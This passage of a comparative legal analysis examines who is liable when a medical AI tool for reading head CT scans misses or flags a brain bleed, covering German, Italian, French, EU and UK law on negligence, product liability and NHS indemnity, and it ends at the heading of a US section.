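Agkatsev and colleagues concede that a doctor can hardly recognise a system's errors if she cannot understand how it reached its result. This is a serious problem for a risk score, but less so for the head CT tool, because the radiologist can look at the scan herself.

In Germany, a patient ordinarily has to convince the court that an error occurred and that it caused the harm. Showing that both are slightly more likely than not is not enough. Section 630h of the Civil Code eases this burden in several situations.

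The presumption that helps patients most applies to gross errors, which are so clearly contrary to established medical practice that they simply should not happen to a doctor. If a gross error was capable of causing the kind of injury the patient suffered, the court presumes that it did, and the defendant has to prove otherwise. A radiologist would probably commit a gross error by signing off the AI's negative result without opening the scan, but probably not by mistaking a faint bleed for a calcification.

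A similar presumption can apply when a doctor fails to order a necessary test. The patient has to show that the test would probably have revealed something so serious that ignoring it would have been a gross error. German courts are fairly lenient towards honest misreadings, so a patient's lawyer would rather argue that the radiologist should have ordered a repeat scan than that she misread the first one. An AI flag supports that argument because it gives her a specific reason to look further.

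Gaps in the medical record also count against the defendant. If the record does not mention a medically necessary step, the court presumes that nobody took it. It is unsettled whether a radiologist must record why she dismissed each AI flag, but a short note would protect her.

Finally, the court presumes fault if the injury came from a general risk that the hospital could fully control, such as badly maintained equipment. The presumption fits a case where the hospital connected an AI tool to the wrong scanner. It fits an ordinary missed bleed poorly, because the hospital can control the tool's settings and updates but not whether the tool detects a particular faint bleed.

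The patient normally has a contract with the hospital, which is liable for its staff. She can also sue the radiologist in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. Under German employment law, an employee ultimately pays nothing for slight negligence, a share of the damages for ordinary negligence and often the full amount for gross negligence. Agkatsev and colleagues advise checking, before using an AI system, that professional indemnity insurance covers the remaining risk.

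### Italy: the hospital first, and decisions for doctors only

Italy's 2017 medical liability law, the Gelli-Bianco law, directs most claims at hospitals. Under Article 7, a hospital is liable in contract for its staff's errors. The patient must prove that her treatment probably caused the harm, and the hospital must then prove that it performed properly or that the failure was beyond its control. An employed doctor is liable only in tort, so the patient must also prove the doctor's fault, and she has five years to sue instead of ten. A hospital that has paid can recover from the doctor only for intent or gross negligence. For gross negligence, the law generally caps the amount at three times the doctor's annual gross pay.

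The law also favours doctors who follow suitable clinical guidelines. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sablone, Bellino and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general exemption from liability under Article 7, but the exemption is in Article 6 and covers only criminal liability for lack of skill. In a civil case, the judge merely takes the doctor's compliance into account when setting damages. The paper's more important point is that a doctor can examine the studies behind a guideline and judge whether it suits her patient, but she can't do the same with an opaque algorithm. It follows that a doctor who obeys an AI recommendation should not get the legal benefits of following a guideline.

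Law 132 of 2025, Italy's general AI statute, reinforces this. Its Article 7 treats medical AI as support for prevention, diagnosis and treatment, and always leaves the decision to doctors. It also gives patients a right to know that AI is in use, and requires medical AI systems to be reliable and periodically checked. The article contains no liability rule, but a radiologist who reported a scan as normal because the AI found nothing would struggle to argue in an Italian court that the AI had made the decision. The article also helps a doctor who overrides the AI for good reasons, because it reserves that judgment for her.

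Italian lawmakers have begun to deal with compensation separately. In June 2026 the cabinet gave preliminary approval to two decrees on AI, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. A draft decree on damage caused by AI would let the injured person sue the liable party's insurer directly but, as NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale* points out, would not require anyone to buy insurance. The right to sue the insurer would therefore be of little use when the liable company is uninsured.

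### France: a duty to inform, and a public fund

Since the 2021 bioethics law, Article L. 4001-3 of the French Public Health Code has required professionals who use a medical device whose algorithm was trained on large datasets to make sure that the patient knows about it and, where relevant, about the resulting interpretation. The professionals involved must have access to the patient data the system used and to its results.

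A patient whose doctor ignored this duty to inform would not automatically be compensated for her brain damage. French courts usually ask what she would have done if she had been informed. Few patients in an emergency department would have refused an AI-assisted reading of their scan, so the breach would probably bring her little compensation. The breach could matter more for a planned operation, where a patient might have chosen a different method.

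Article L. 1142-1 of the code makes professionals and hospitals liable for the injury itself only if they were at fault, with exceptions for defective health products and some infections. French administrative courts have held public hospitals liable without fault for defective equipment, including a heated mattress that burned a boy during surgery in Besançon. In 2011, the EU Court of Justice accepted this as compatible with the product liability rules of the time. If courts applied the same principle to AI, a patient could recover damages from a public hospital for a defective tool even if every clinician had behaved reasonably. Patients sue the public hospital rather than its doctors, who are personally liable only for misconduct that courts regard as separate from their duties.

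In France, if nobody is liable, the public body ONIAM compensates some serious medical accidents. The accident must be directly attributable to prevention, diagnosis or care, and its consequences must be abnormal given the patient's condition. It must also be severe, for instance by leaving a permanent impairment of more than 24 per cent. A patient injured by an AI-guided procedure might qualify. A patient whose brain bleed was missed would have more difficulty qualifying, because the bleed caused her brain damage, not anything the hospital did to her. ONIAM can also pay when a liable party's insurer refuses to make an offer, and then seek to recover the money from the insurer.

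### The AI Liability Directive that never became law

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault claims easier to prove across the EU. The directive would have left the definition of fault largely to national law. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and could have presumed a breach of the duty of care if a provider or user refused.

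Under a second presumption, the court would have presumed that the hospital's fault caused the AI's output. The patient would first have had to prove that the hospital had failed to use or monitor the system according to its instructions, or to suspend it when necessary, that this failure was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output had caused her injury. The hospital would then have had to disprove the link between its fault and the output.

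Ampovska, who treats the proposed directive as still pending, believes it would directly link liability to failures of oversight. This overstates its reach for many medical tools, because recital 15 excluded cases in which an AI only gave information or advice and a person then made the decision that caused the damage. The directive would have covered an insulin pump that delivered a wrong dose by itself, but not a radiologist who misread a scan after seeing the AI's result.

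The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. The European Parliament returned to the subject in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and a Green colleague wanted a new liability act that also covered testing and development. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, discussed the case for a renewed approach in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

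Kokalari's answer does not help injured patients, because the AI Act provides no compensation. Reviving the 2022 text would also do little for patients harmed by a clinician's decision, unless lawmakers extended it to AI that advises people.

### What changes for manufacturers

The product liability reform did pass. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps manufacturers strictly liable for death, personal injury and some other damage caused by defective products. Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product, which settles whether a program sold without a machine counts. Agkatsev and colleagues note that the directive's recitals treat an AI system's provider as its manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

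A hospital can also become a manufacturer. The definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a hospital that trains its own bleed detector may be liable for the detector's defects. A hospital that substantially modifies a purchased tool may also be liable, for example if it changes the tool's purpose in a way that the maker did not foresee and that increases the risk.

The patient still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test is awkward to apply to a tool that everyone knows will sometimes be wrong. If the manufacturer says that the tool finds 95 per cent of bleeds, a single miss could be one of the expected 5 per cent. A product is also not defective merely because a competitor's is better. Under Article 7, however, courts must consider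 foreseeable use, so a patient could argue that the manufacturer should have expected tired radiologists to trust a negative result. Courts must also consider any failure of a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage". A patient could argue that this describes a tool meant to catch emergencies, though the manufacturer would reply that the tool's purpose is to assist a radiologist.

The patient therefore needs evidence about the tool's performance, which the manufacturer usually holds. Under Article 9, a patient who has shown that her claim is plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of the relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets and can also require the company to present its evidence in an understandable form. The duty applies to the defendant in the product claim, so if the hospital holds the logs and the patient is suing only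 the manufacturer, she has to rely on national procedural law to get them.

Article 10 then adds several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Showing one patient's result under another's name would be an obvious malfunction, but missing a faint bleed would not.
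- Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the patient shows they are likely.

Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a patient seeking compensation who proves that a tool's design prevented effective oversight could use the presumption about safety requirements to ask the court to presume a defect. EU law has no such presumption against a hospital that breaches Article 26. If lawmakers take medical devices out of most of the AI Act, the patient would instead have to rely on whatever oversight requirements device law contains.

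Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission, such as a clinician's, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. If a defective tool and a careless radiologist together cause €1 million of damage, the patient can claim the full €1 million from the manufacturer, even if the radiologist was mostly to blame. The patient's claim can be reduced only if the patient, or someone for whom the patient is responsible, was also at fault.

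The manufacturer may then try to recover part of the money from the hospital. The directive's right of recourse, in Article 14, covers only claims between economic operators, meaning manufacturers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain. A hospital that only uses the tool is not an economic operator, so national law and the purchase contract determine how it and the manufacturer share the cost. Article 15 bars contract terms that limit the manufacturer's liability to the patient, but it does not bar a hospital from promising to reimburse the manufacturer. A hospital that signs such a clause could have to pay for the tool's defects as well as its own radiologist's mistakes.

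### A deadline that many countries are missing

Member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by September only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and another twelve had drafts. Baird (2026) lists France, Ireland and Austria among seven countries that had taken first steps but had not published a draft.

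Germany has since caught up. Its parliament passed the necessary act in October, and the act takes effect on the deadline (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Italy's parliament held hearings on a draft decree in September (Radio Radicale, 2026, *Commissione Giustizia della Camera*). Austria finished consulting on a draft in November, but its government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

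The delay affects patients because a directive does not normally create obligations between private parties until national law adopts it. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient could not directly rely on the new presumptions against a private manufacturer. She could ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, as far as the wording of that law allows. She could also sue the state for failing to implement the directive, but that is a slow way to get compensation.

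Even in Germany, the new rules will not help most patients at first. They cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. A head CT tool that a hospital installed in 2025 stays under the old rules. It is less clear what happens when a manufacturer sells a new copy of unchanged software in 2027, or when an update substantially changes an old tool.

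Patients generally have three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The claim expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### The flagged bleed and the missed bleed in an EU court

If the head CT tool reached the market in 2027, in a country that has adopted the directive, the patient with the undetected bleed could sue three parties.

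| Defendant | What the patient must prove | AI flags the bleed, radiologist dismisses it | AI and radiologist both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Staff error or poor organisation, and causation, with help from national rules on proof | Usually the best target | Good target if a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed |
| Radiologist | Her own fault, and causation | Possible in Germany and Italy, but rarely necessary | The same, and weaker if the bleed was faint |
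| Manufacturer | A defect, and causation, but no fault | Weak, since the tool worked | Serious target if the tool performed worse than people could expect |

If the radiologist dismissed a correct flag, the patient would focus on the reason for the dismissal. In Germany she would look for a gross error or a missing follow-up test. In Italy she would sue the hospital in contract, and the hospital would have to prove that its staff performed properly. In France she would have to prove fault, and a public hospital would pay for its radiologist's ordinary mistakes. The manufacturer would become relevant only if she could show that the tool produced so many false alarms, or displayed its warnings so badly, that radiologists predictably ignored it.

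If the tool also missed the bleed, the patient should consider suing both the hospital and the manufacturer. She would seek disclosure from the manufacturer of how often the tool misses such bleeds on this type of scanner. If the rate is far higher than advertised, a defect is likely. She must also show that the defect contributed to her injury. The manufacturer may answer that the radiologist read the scan before opening the AI's result and would have reported the scan as normal anyway. The patient would reply that a flag would have made the radiologist look again.

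French, Italian and German courts treat a patient's lost chance of recovery differently. Suppose prompt treatment would have prevented the damage in 40 of 100 such patients. A French court that found fault could award about 40 per cent of the damages for the lost chance. An Italian court would ordinarily reject a claim for the whole injury, because the damage would probably have happened even with prompt treatment, but might compensate the lost chance separately. A German court does not compensate lost chances, so the patient would ordinarily get nothing. If the radiologist's error was gross, however, the German patient could receive full damages, because the hospital would have to disprove causation and could hardly do so when treatment works in 40 per cent of cases.

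Article 5 of the directive lets both the patient and those who have taken over her rights, such as health insurers that have paid for her care, sue the manufacturer. German law transfers such claims to the public insurers automatically. An insurer with decades of nursing costs to recover may have more reason than the patient to pay for experts who can examine the tool.

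## The United Kingdom: professional duties, negligence and NHS indemnity

Great Britain has no equivalent of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. No British statute makes the developer of a medical AI system design it for human oversight, or makes a hospital assign a competent person to supervise it. British hospitals may benefit from Article 14 anyway, since a developer that also sells in the EU is unlikely to build a second version without the oversight features. But the duty to supervise has to come from other sources: professional standards, NHS safety rules, device regulation and data protection law. (Northern Ireland still follows EU medical device law.)

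### Where the duty to oversee comes from

Individual clinicians have the most direct duty. The General Medical Council (GMC) licenses doctors, and HSJ (2026), a health service trade journal, quotes GMC guidance that makes them "responsible for the decisions they take when using new technologies like AI". The GMC also expects doctors to discuss such technologies with patients, including the alternatives and any uncertainties. An employed radiologist has almost no duties of her own under the AI Act, but the GMC could act against her for signing AI reports unread, even if every report was correct. The GMC's principles are general and do not specify whether she should look at the scan or the AI's result first.

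Two NHS standards cover the safety of health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Each organisation needs a Clinical Safety Officer, who is a registered clinician with training in risk management, and a log of the ways the software could harm patients. For the head CT tool, an obvious entry would be that a radiologist accepts a false negative. The trust would then record what it does about that risk, such as requiring the radiologist to read the scan before opening the tool's result. A patient's lawyer can ask for the log, and a trust would struggle to explain why it had identified a risk and done nothing about it.

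In its 2026 guidance on AI, NHS Resolution tells clinicians always to check an AI result before making a clinical decision, as they would any other test result. It says trusts should make sure clinicians can interpret the tool's recommendations. Trusts should also monitor the tool for "drift", a change in performance over time, and control who may alter the thresholds that trigger a warning. The guidance is not law, but a trust would struggle to argue that these precautions are unreasonable when the body that pays its claims has recommended them.

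Device regulation is looser than in the EU. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 derive from an older EU directive that had no special rule for software, so developers can more easily place a program in Class I, the lowest risk class, and certify it themselves. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert panel, says many AI products have reached the market this way and thinks some need more scrutiny before hospitals use them (HTN, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the device regulator, does not treat software as a device if it only transcribes or summarises consultations, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. The clinician who signs an AI-drafted note may therefore be the first person outside the company to check what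 the software wrote.

Data protection law contains the closest thing to a general British rule on human oversight. It restricts significant decisions about people made without meaningful human involvement, with tighter restrictions on those that rely on health data. Where such decisions are lawful, the person affected can ask for human intervention and contest the result. NHS Resolution refers its members to Article 22 of the UK GDPR for these rules, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D.

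A radiologist who reads the scan and writes her own report is clearly involved in the decision. If she approves a batch of negative results without opening the images, a patient could argue that her involvement was not meaningful and that the AI in effect made the decision alone. The same argument could apply to a triage tool that sends a patient to the back of the queue before anyone has looked at her. These rules protect people from automated decisions but do not require the human who intervenes to be competent at reading scans.

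### Bolam and Bolitho

English courts use a test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) to decide whether a clinician was negligent. John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor gave without a muscle relaxant or restraints. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use either. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors in the same field accepts as proper, even if others would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital.

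The House of Lords limited this in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A doctor had failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, and the boy suffered severe brain damage. She said she would not have intubated him even if she had come, and the experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. The Lords held that a judge may reject expert opinion that does not withstand logical analysis. They expected such rejections to be rare, and the boy's family lost the case.

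Together the two cases give radiologists some freedom in how they work with AI. Suppose some departments read the scan before opening the AI's result, while others look at both together because it is faster. If responsible radiologists support each method and can give sensible reasons for it, neither is negligent. A department that lets its staff approve negative results without looking at the scan is in a weaker position. Even if many busy departments did the same, a judge could question the logic of employing a radiologist as a safeguard without having her look at the scan. NHS Resolution accepts that *Bolam* and *Bolitho* still govern these claims, and notes that no case has yet clarified how they apply to care with AI.

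*Bolam* gives less protection to a clinician who misreads an image. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), screeners had reported cervical smears as negative, and the women later developed cancer. The trial judge first decided, with the help of experts, what was on the slides. He then asked whether a reasonably competent screener could have treated them as normal, and found that the screeners had been negligent. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision. A court could approach a missed bleed in the same way, starting with what the scan shows. The AI's failure to find the bleed might help the radiologist argue that it was hard to see, but the court would still make its own finding about the scan.

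Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors have had to disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, so *Bolam* does not govern how much to tell a patient either. Doctors might therefore need to mention that they are using a new AI tool to plan an operation. AI use is less likely to matter for an emergency scan that a radiologist reads anyway.

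### The Taskforce's statement on AI harms

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* on 7 July 2026. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), six barristers wrote the text, and the taskforce's chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls is the most senior civil judge in England and Wales. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. Scotland has its own law of negligence, though its test for doctors is similar.

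The statement does not bind any court (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), but it is likely to carry weight because judges have often cited the Taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets and digital securities (Burges Salmon). England and Wales have no legislation on AI liability, and the Taskforce sees little need for a special regime (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026).

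Professionals who use AI are mostly subject to ordinary negligence law. The Taskforce expects courts to hear expert evidence on what a reasonable professional would have done with the particular task, and to consider regulators' guidelines. Clyde & Co add that failing to investigate a tool before using it will count against a defendant. This is a practical problem in hospitals, where the radiologist on duty usually did not choose the tool. She can reasonably expect the trust to have checked it before buying, but she still needs to know what kinds of bleed it tends to miss.

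The Taskforce also considers that a professional could be negligent for not using AI. It gives the example of a radiologist who declines to use a system that is effective at finding tumours. Under *Bolitho*, a court could reject her reasons if they did not withstand logical analysis. This does not mean she would be negligent if she used the system and disagreed with it. That situation raises different questions about how much weight a better average record should carry in one patient's case.

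According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final version of the statement covers non-delegable duties more fully than the draft. These duties stop an NHS trust from blaming the developer of a defective diagnostic tool, but their scope is less clear. The leading case, *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), concerned a pupil who suffered brain damage during a school swimming lesson run by contractors. The Supreme Court held that the education authority would be liable if the contractors had been careless. A non-delegable duty of this kind is a duty to see that whoever does the work takes reasonable care, so it is normally breached only if someone has failed to take that care.

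If the developer of the head CT tool released an update without testing it, a patient could argue that the trust is liable for the developer's carelessness. But suppose the developer tested the tool properly, the trust chose it sensibly, and the radiologist read the scan with care, yet the tool missed a faint bleed, as every such tool sometimes will. It is then hard to see who has breached a duty. Clyde & Co describe a similar case, in which a clinician reasonably relied on an AI output that turned out to be wrong, and expect the defence to argue that she breached no duty. The patient would then have to consider pursuing the developer or supplier instead.

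This is also why a warning from medical defence organisations in January 2026 needs some qualification. *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* (Pye, 2026) reports them as saying that doctors could not use a faulty tool as a defence to negligence and should treat AI as "just another tool". That is right for a doctor who failed to check a result she should have checked, but a doctor has not been negligent if no reasonable doctor would have noticed the fault.

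To prove causation, the patient has to show what would probably have happened with proper care. Clyde & Co expect this to be difficult when nobody can reproduce what the AI would have displayed if the clinician had used it correctly. A supplier may have updated the software several times before the case reaches court, which is one reason NHS Resolution asks trusts to record which version was in use and when.

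The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why patients should not also rely on "material contribution to damage". This approach allows a patient to succeed when negligence and another cause together produced an injury and doctors cannot say how much each contributed. For example, a patient's brain may swell during a delay that began with a carelessly configured triage tool and continued because no operating theatre was free. She would have to prove that the first part of the delay made a more than trivial contribution to the damage, but not that she would have recovered fully without the tool.

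### Who pays for an NHS clinician's mistake

An NHS trust is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence, so a patient injured by a radiologist's careless report would normally sue the trust. In England, trusts contribute to NHS Resolution's Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts, which pays the damages. A separate state scheme covers NHS general practice. Under long-standing NHS policy, trusts do not recover damages from the member of staff. In Germany and Italy, by contrast, an employer can recover part of the damages from an employee who was grossly negligent.

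NHS Resolution has confirmed that these schemes cover care involving AI, on their usual terms.

| Situation | Scheme cover |
|---|---|
| Employee uses an approved tool to treat NHS patients | Yes |
| Employee uses an unapproved tool to treat NHS patients in the course of her work | Yes |
| Trust treats NHS patients in a trial or pilot of an AI tool | Yes |
| Trust treats a private patient and the income goes to the trust | Yes |
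| Clinician treats a private patient and the income goes to her | No |
| Clinician faces a criminal charge of gross negligence after wilfully departing from procedures | No cover for her defence |

State cover helps protect the patient when a doctor pastes her symptoms into a chatbot that the trust has never approved. The patient did not choose the chatbot, and without that cover she could be left with a claim against an individual who could not pay it. The doctor still takes a risk, because her employer can discipline her, she may have breached confidentiality, and her use of a tool that nobody had checked would help the patient to prove negligence.

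Whether the trust can recover any of the money depends on its contract with the supplier. NHS Resolution advises trusts to require suppliers to hold enough indemnity cover and to set out how the trust can recover its losses. It also warns that trusts that agree to carry the supplier's risk could expose themselves to additional liability.

Doctors in private practice have to arrange their own indemnity. Some buy insurance, while others belong to a medical defence organisation, which may have discretion over whether to help with a claim. Clyde & Co warn insurers about "silent AI", meaning policies that neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude losses from AI-assisted decisions. A radiologist who reads scans privately with an AI tool would be sensible to ask her insurer in writing whether her policy covers such losses.

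Claims about AI are still unusual, so NHS Resolution asks its members to report potential ones early. It also wants clinicians to record how they considered an AI output and why they followed or overrode it. For chatbots, Clyde & Co also recommends noting the prompt, the reason for using the tool and how the answer fitted the patient. A radiologist with a hundred scans to read cannot write a paragraph about each one, but she could write a few words on every flag she dismisses, such as "calcification, unchanged since 2023". These notes would probably help her more in court than a standard sentence saying she had considered the AI's output.

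### Complaints to professional regulators

Indemnity does not protect a doctor from suspension or other consequences if the GMC finds that her fitness to practise is impaired, although a defence organisation may pay for her lawyers. The GMC can also begin an investigation when no patient has been injured.

UK regulators have begun to receive complaints about clinicians' use of AI. According to HSJ, the GMC received eight in 2025, each about a different doctor, and another six about five doctors in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the 2025 complaints at the initial stage and investigated two, one of which was still open in July. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025 and one in the first half of 2026. One of the five led to a full investigation.

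These numbers are small for regulators that deal with thousands of complaints a year, and most of the doctors' cases from 2025 ended quickly, so they do not establish that AI has caused a surge in misconduct. But they do show that clinicians already risk discipline over their use of AI, even though English courts have not yet decided how *Bolam* applies to it. HSJ adds that organisations would be responsible for some failures, such as using AI to share data improperly through electronic records, and that much remains unclear.

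### Is software a product?

A patient who cannot prove that anyone was careless might bring a strict product liability claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but the Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity". It is doubtful whether that includes software. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996), a judge in the Court of Appeal suggested that a disk containing a program counts as goods but that the program itself does not. The case concerned a contract, and the remark did not bind later courts.

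Whether a patient has a product claim could depend on how the hospital accessed the AI, even if the difference means nothing to her. She might have a claim for a defect in a bleed detector built into the scanner, but might not if the hospital sent her images to the same detector over the internet. NHS Resolution also notes that product liability law may not cover delayed harm. A claim under the 1987 Act generally expires ten years after the producer supplied the product, which could be too early for a patient whose slow-growing tumour an AI tool missed.

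The Medical Protection Society, which supports and indemnifies doctors, wants the government to pass a law that clearly classifies AI systems as products. Its report *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) argues that the current law leaves the NHS and its staff "unfairly exposed", according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*. If patients struggle to sue developers, they will probably sue the NHS or a private clinician for negligence instead. The society fears that clinicians could become a "liability sink", as a *Guardian* story reposted on Patient Safety Learning's website put it. A liability sink is a person who takes the legal blame for the failures of a system they had little control over.

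The society has a financial interest in this, because it helps to pay claims against its members in private practice. But its prediction about whom patients will sue is sound. NHS Resolution considers it "far more likely" that patients will pursue the NHS organisation that treated them than the developer. A patient who sues a clinician still has to prove negligence, so a clinician who took reasonable care has a defence whether or not the law treats software as a product. The patient then loses most from the gap in the law, because she may have nobody left to claim against.

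The gap also hurts trusts that have been negligent. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a trust can ask a developer to share the damages only if the developer is also liable to the patient. If the tool is not a product and the developer took reasonable care, the trust has to rely on its contract. Classifying software as a product would therefore spread the cost of some claims. It would not excuse a radiologist who had failed to look at the scan.

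Reform is possible but not close. The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, plans to review whether the definition of a product should include software and other digital technology. In July 2026, Clyde & Co expected a public consultation before the end of the year and thought any changes might take some time after that. The EU's new directive expressly treats software as a product from 9 December 2026. Once member states have adopted it, a patient in France may have a strict liability claim over cloud software, while a patient in England would have to claim in negligence over the same software.

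### The National Commission's evidence and recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on new rules. At a meeting that November, members agreed that uncertainty about liability was a "significant blocker" to adoption, according to the *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*. The Commission then asked the public, clinicians and companies for evidence and received 761 responses, about two-thirds of them from individuals.

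The MHRA's summary (2026) shows widespread dissatisfaction with the law on liability, though for different reasons. Among patients and members of the public, 75 per cent considered existing laws unfit for AI. About half of health professionals and of healthcare providers agreed, and roughly another third of each group thought the laws worked in most cases but left gaps. In industry, 62 per cent thought the laws worked in most cases but left gaps, and 14 per cent thought the law was sufficient.

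People chose whether to respond, so these percentages do not measure national opinion. They are better evidence of confidence in the law than of whether it fails, since few patients will have had reason to study product liability. Half of the professionals who responded do not trust the current law to deal with AI, and that could affect how they use it even if the Taskforce is right that the law can cope.

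The Commission asked people about two scenarios that closely resemble the running head CT case. In one, a professional wrongly overrides a correct AI, and in the other, she follows an incorrect one. Respondents disagreed about who should be liable. Some chose the professional because she makes the final decision, while others chose the provider that deployed the tool or the manufacturer that built it. Many wanted to divide liability according to what each party had done. Respondents agreed far more about oversight. They wanted AI to support clinical decisions and clinicians to remain responsible for them.

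These wishes may not be compatible. If clinicians keep responsibility for every decision, a patient's lawyer will naturally start with the clinician, however many other parties contributed to the error. Dividing liability would require a way to hold those parties to account as well.

The Commission published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. They include staged authorisation for new AI models, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to learner drivers' L-plates. Hospitals would first use a model under close supervision, and the MHRA would authorise it more fully once it had performed safely. This supervision could require extra clinical time from early users before the tool saves them any.

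The Commission also wants continuous monitoring of devices in use, stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA and a toolbox to help hospitals judge whether they are ready for a product. Its nearest equivalent to Article 14 is a recommendation that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on human factors, meaning how people work with a device. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, welcomed the recommendation in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). Such guidance could lead to better warnings and displays, but it would not by itself give hospitals or patients a legal right to them.

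On liability, the Commission proposed a model of shared responsibility. Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers would state which risks each will control, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" (report quoted by HTN). Such a contract could help a radiologist, for example by obliging the supplier to report falling accuracy and the trust to respond. But it does not change her duty to the patient, and a patient who is not a party to the contract usually cannot enforce it.

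According to HTN, the Commission also recommended that the health department bring organisations together so that patients can obtain redress when their care is worse than they could reasonably expect. This standard is close to the existing definition of negligence. Read literally, it would not help a patient injured by a defective tool that everyone had used with reasonable care.

Sarah Townley of the Medical Protection Society welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a liability sink, but was disappointed that it did not specifically recommend updating product liability law, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. Her criticism seems fair, because the Commission's members had identified uncertain liability as an obstacle at the start of their work, and doubts about the 1987 Act are among its most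 specific causes.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), which also sets out first steps. MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) tells health professionals that the changes could clarify their responsibilities. Acceptance does not itself change the law, so a radiologist who reads a scan in December 2026 has the same duties as she had before the Commission reported.

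### The flagged bleed and the missed bleed in an English hospital

If an English NHS radiologist dismisses the AI's correct flag as a calcification, the patient will sue the trust. Experts will help the court decide whether a competent radiologist could have reported the scan as normal. The flag matters because it directed her to the right place. If she compared the spot with an older scan and noted why she thought it harmless, she has a reasonable chance of defending her decision. If the logs show that she closed the warning after two seconds, experts may struggle to support her.

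If the court finds the radiologist negligent and finds that prompt treatment would probably have prevented the brain damage, the trust is vicariously liable and NHS Resolution's scheme pays the damages. The radiologist pays nothing herself, but the patient's family, a colleague or her employer could refer her to the GMC.

When the AI misses the bleed too, the patient can still win a claim against the trust if a competent radiologist would have seen it. She can also allege that the trust chose the tool badly or ignored signs of drift. If the bleed was so faint that most radiologists would have missed it, she needs to consider a claim against the developer. Whether she can claim in strict liability may depend on how the hospital installed the software. Unlike French courts, English courts do not compensate a lost chance of recovery in such cases, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Gregg v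 Scott* (2005).

If the same radiologist makes the same mistake at a private hospital, the compensation comes from a different source. Consultants there are often self-employed, so the hospital may not be vicariously liable for her, and the state scheme does not cover work she does for her own income. The patient would claim against her personally, and her insurer would have to decide whether a policy that does not mention AI covers the report.

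## The United States: malpractice law, device rules and state statutes

American federal law has no general rule that a clinician must supervise medical AI. The FDA regulates the device, and Congress has told it not to interfere with how doctors use devices that are lawfully on the market. No federal statute requires hospitals to choose, train and support the person who checks the output, as Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will. State malpractice law mostly determines what a radiologist owes her patient, though a few states have begun to add statutes on AI.

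### Custom, reasonable care and juries

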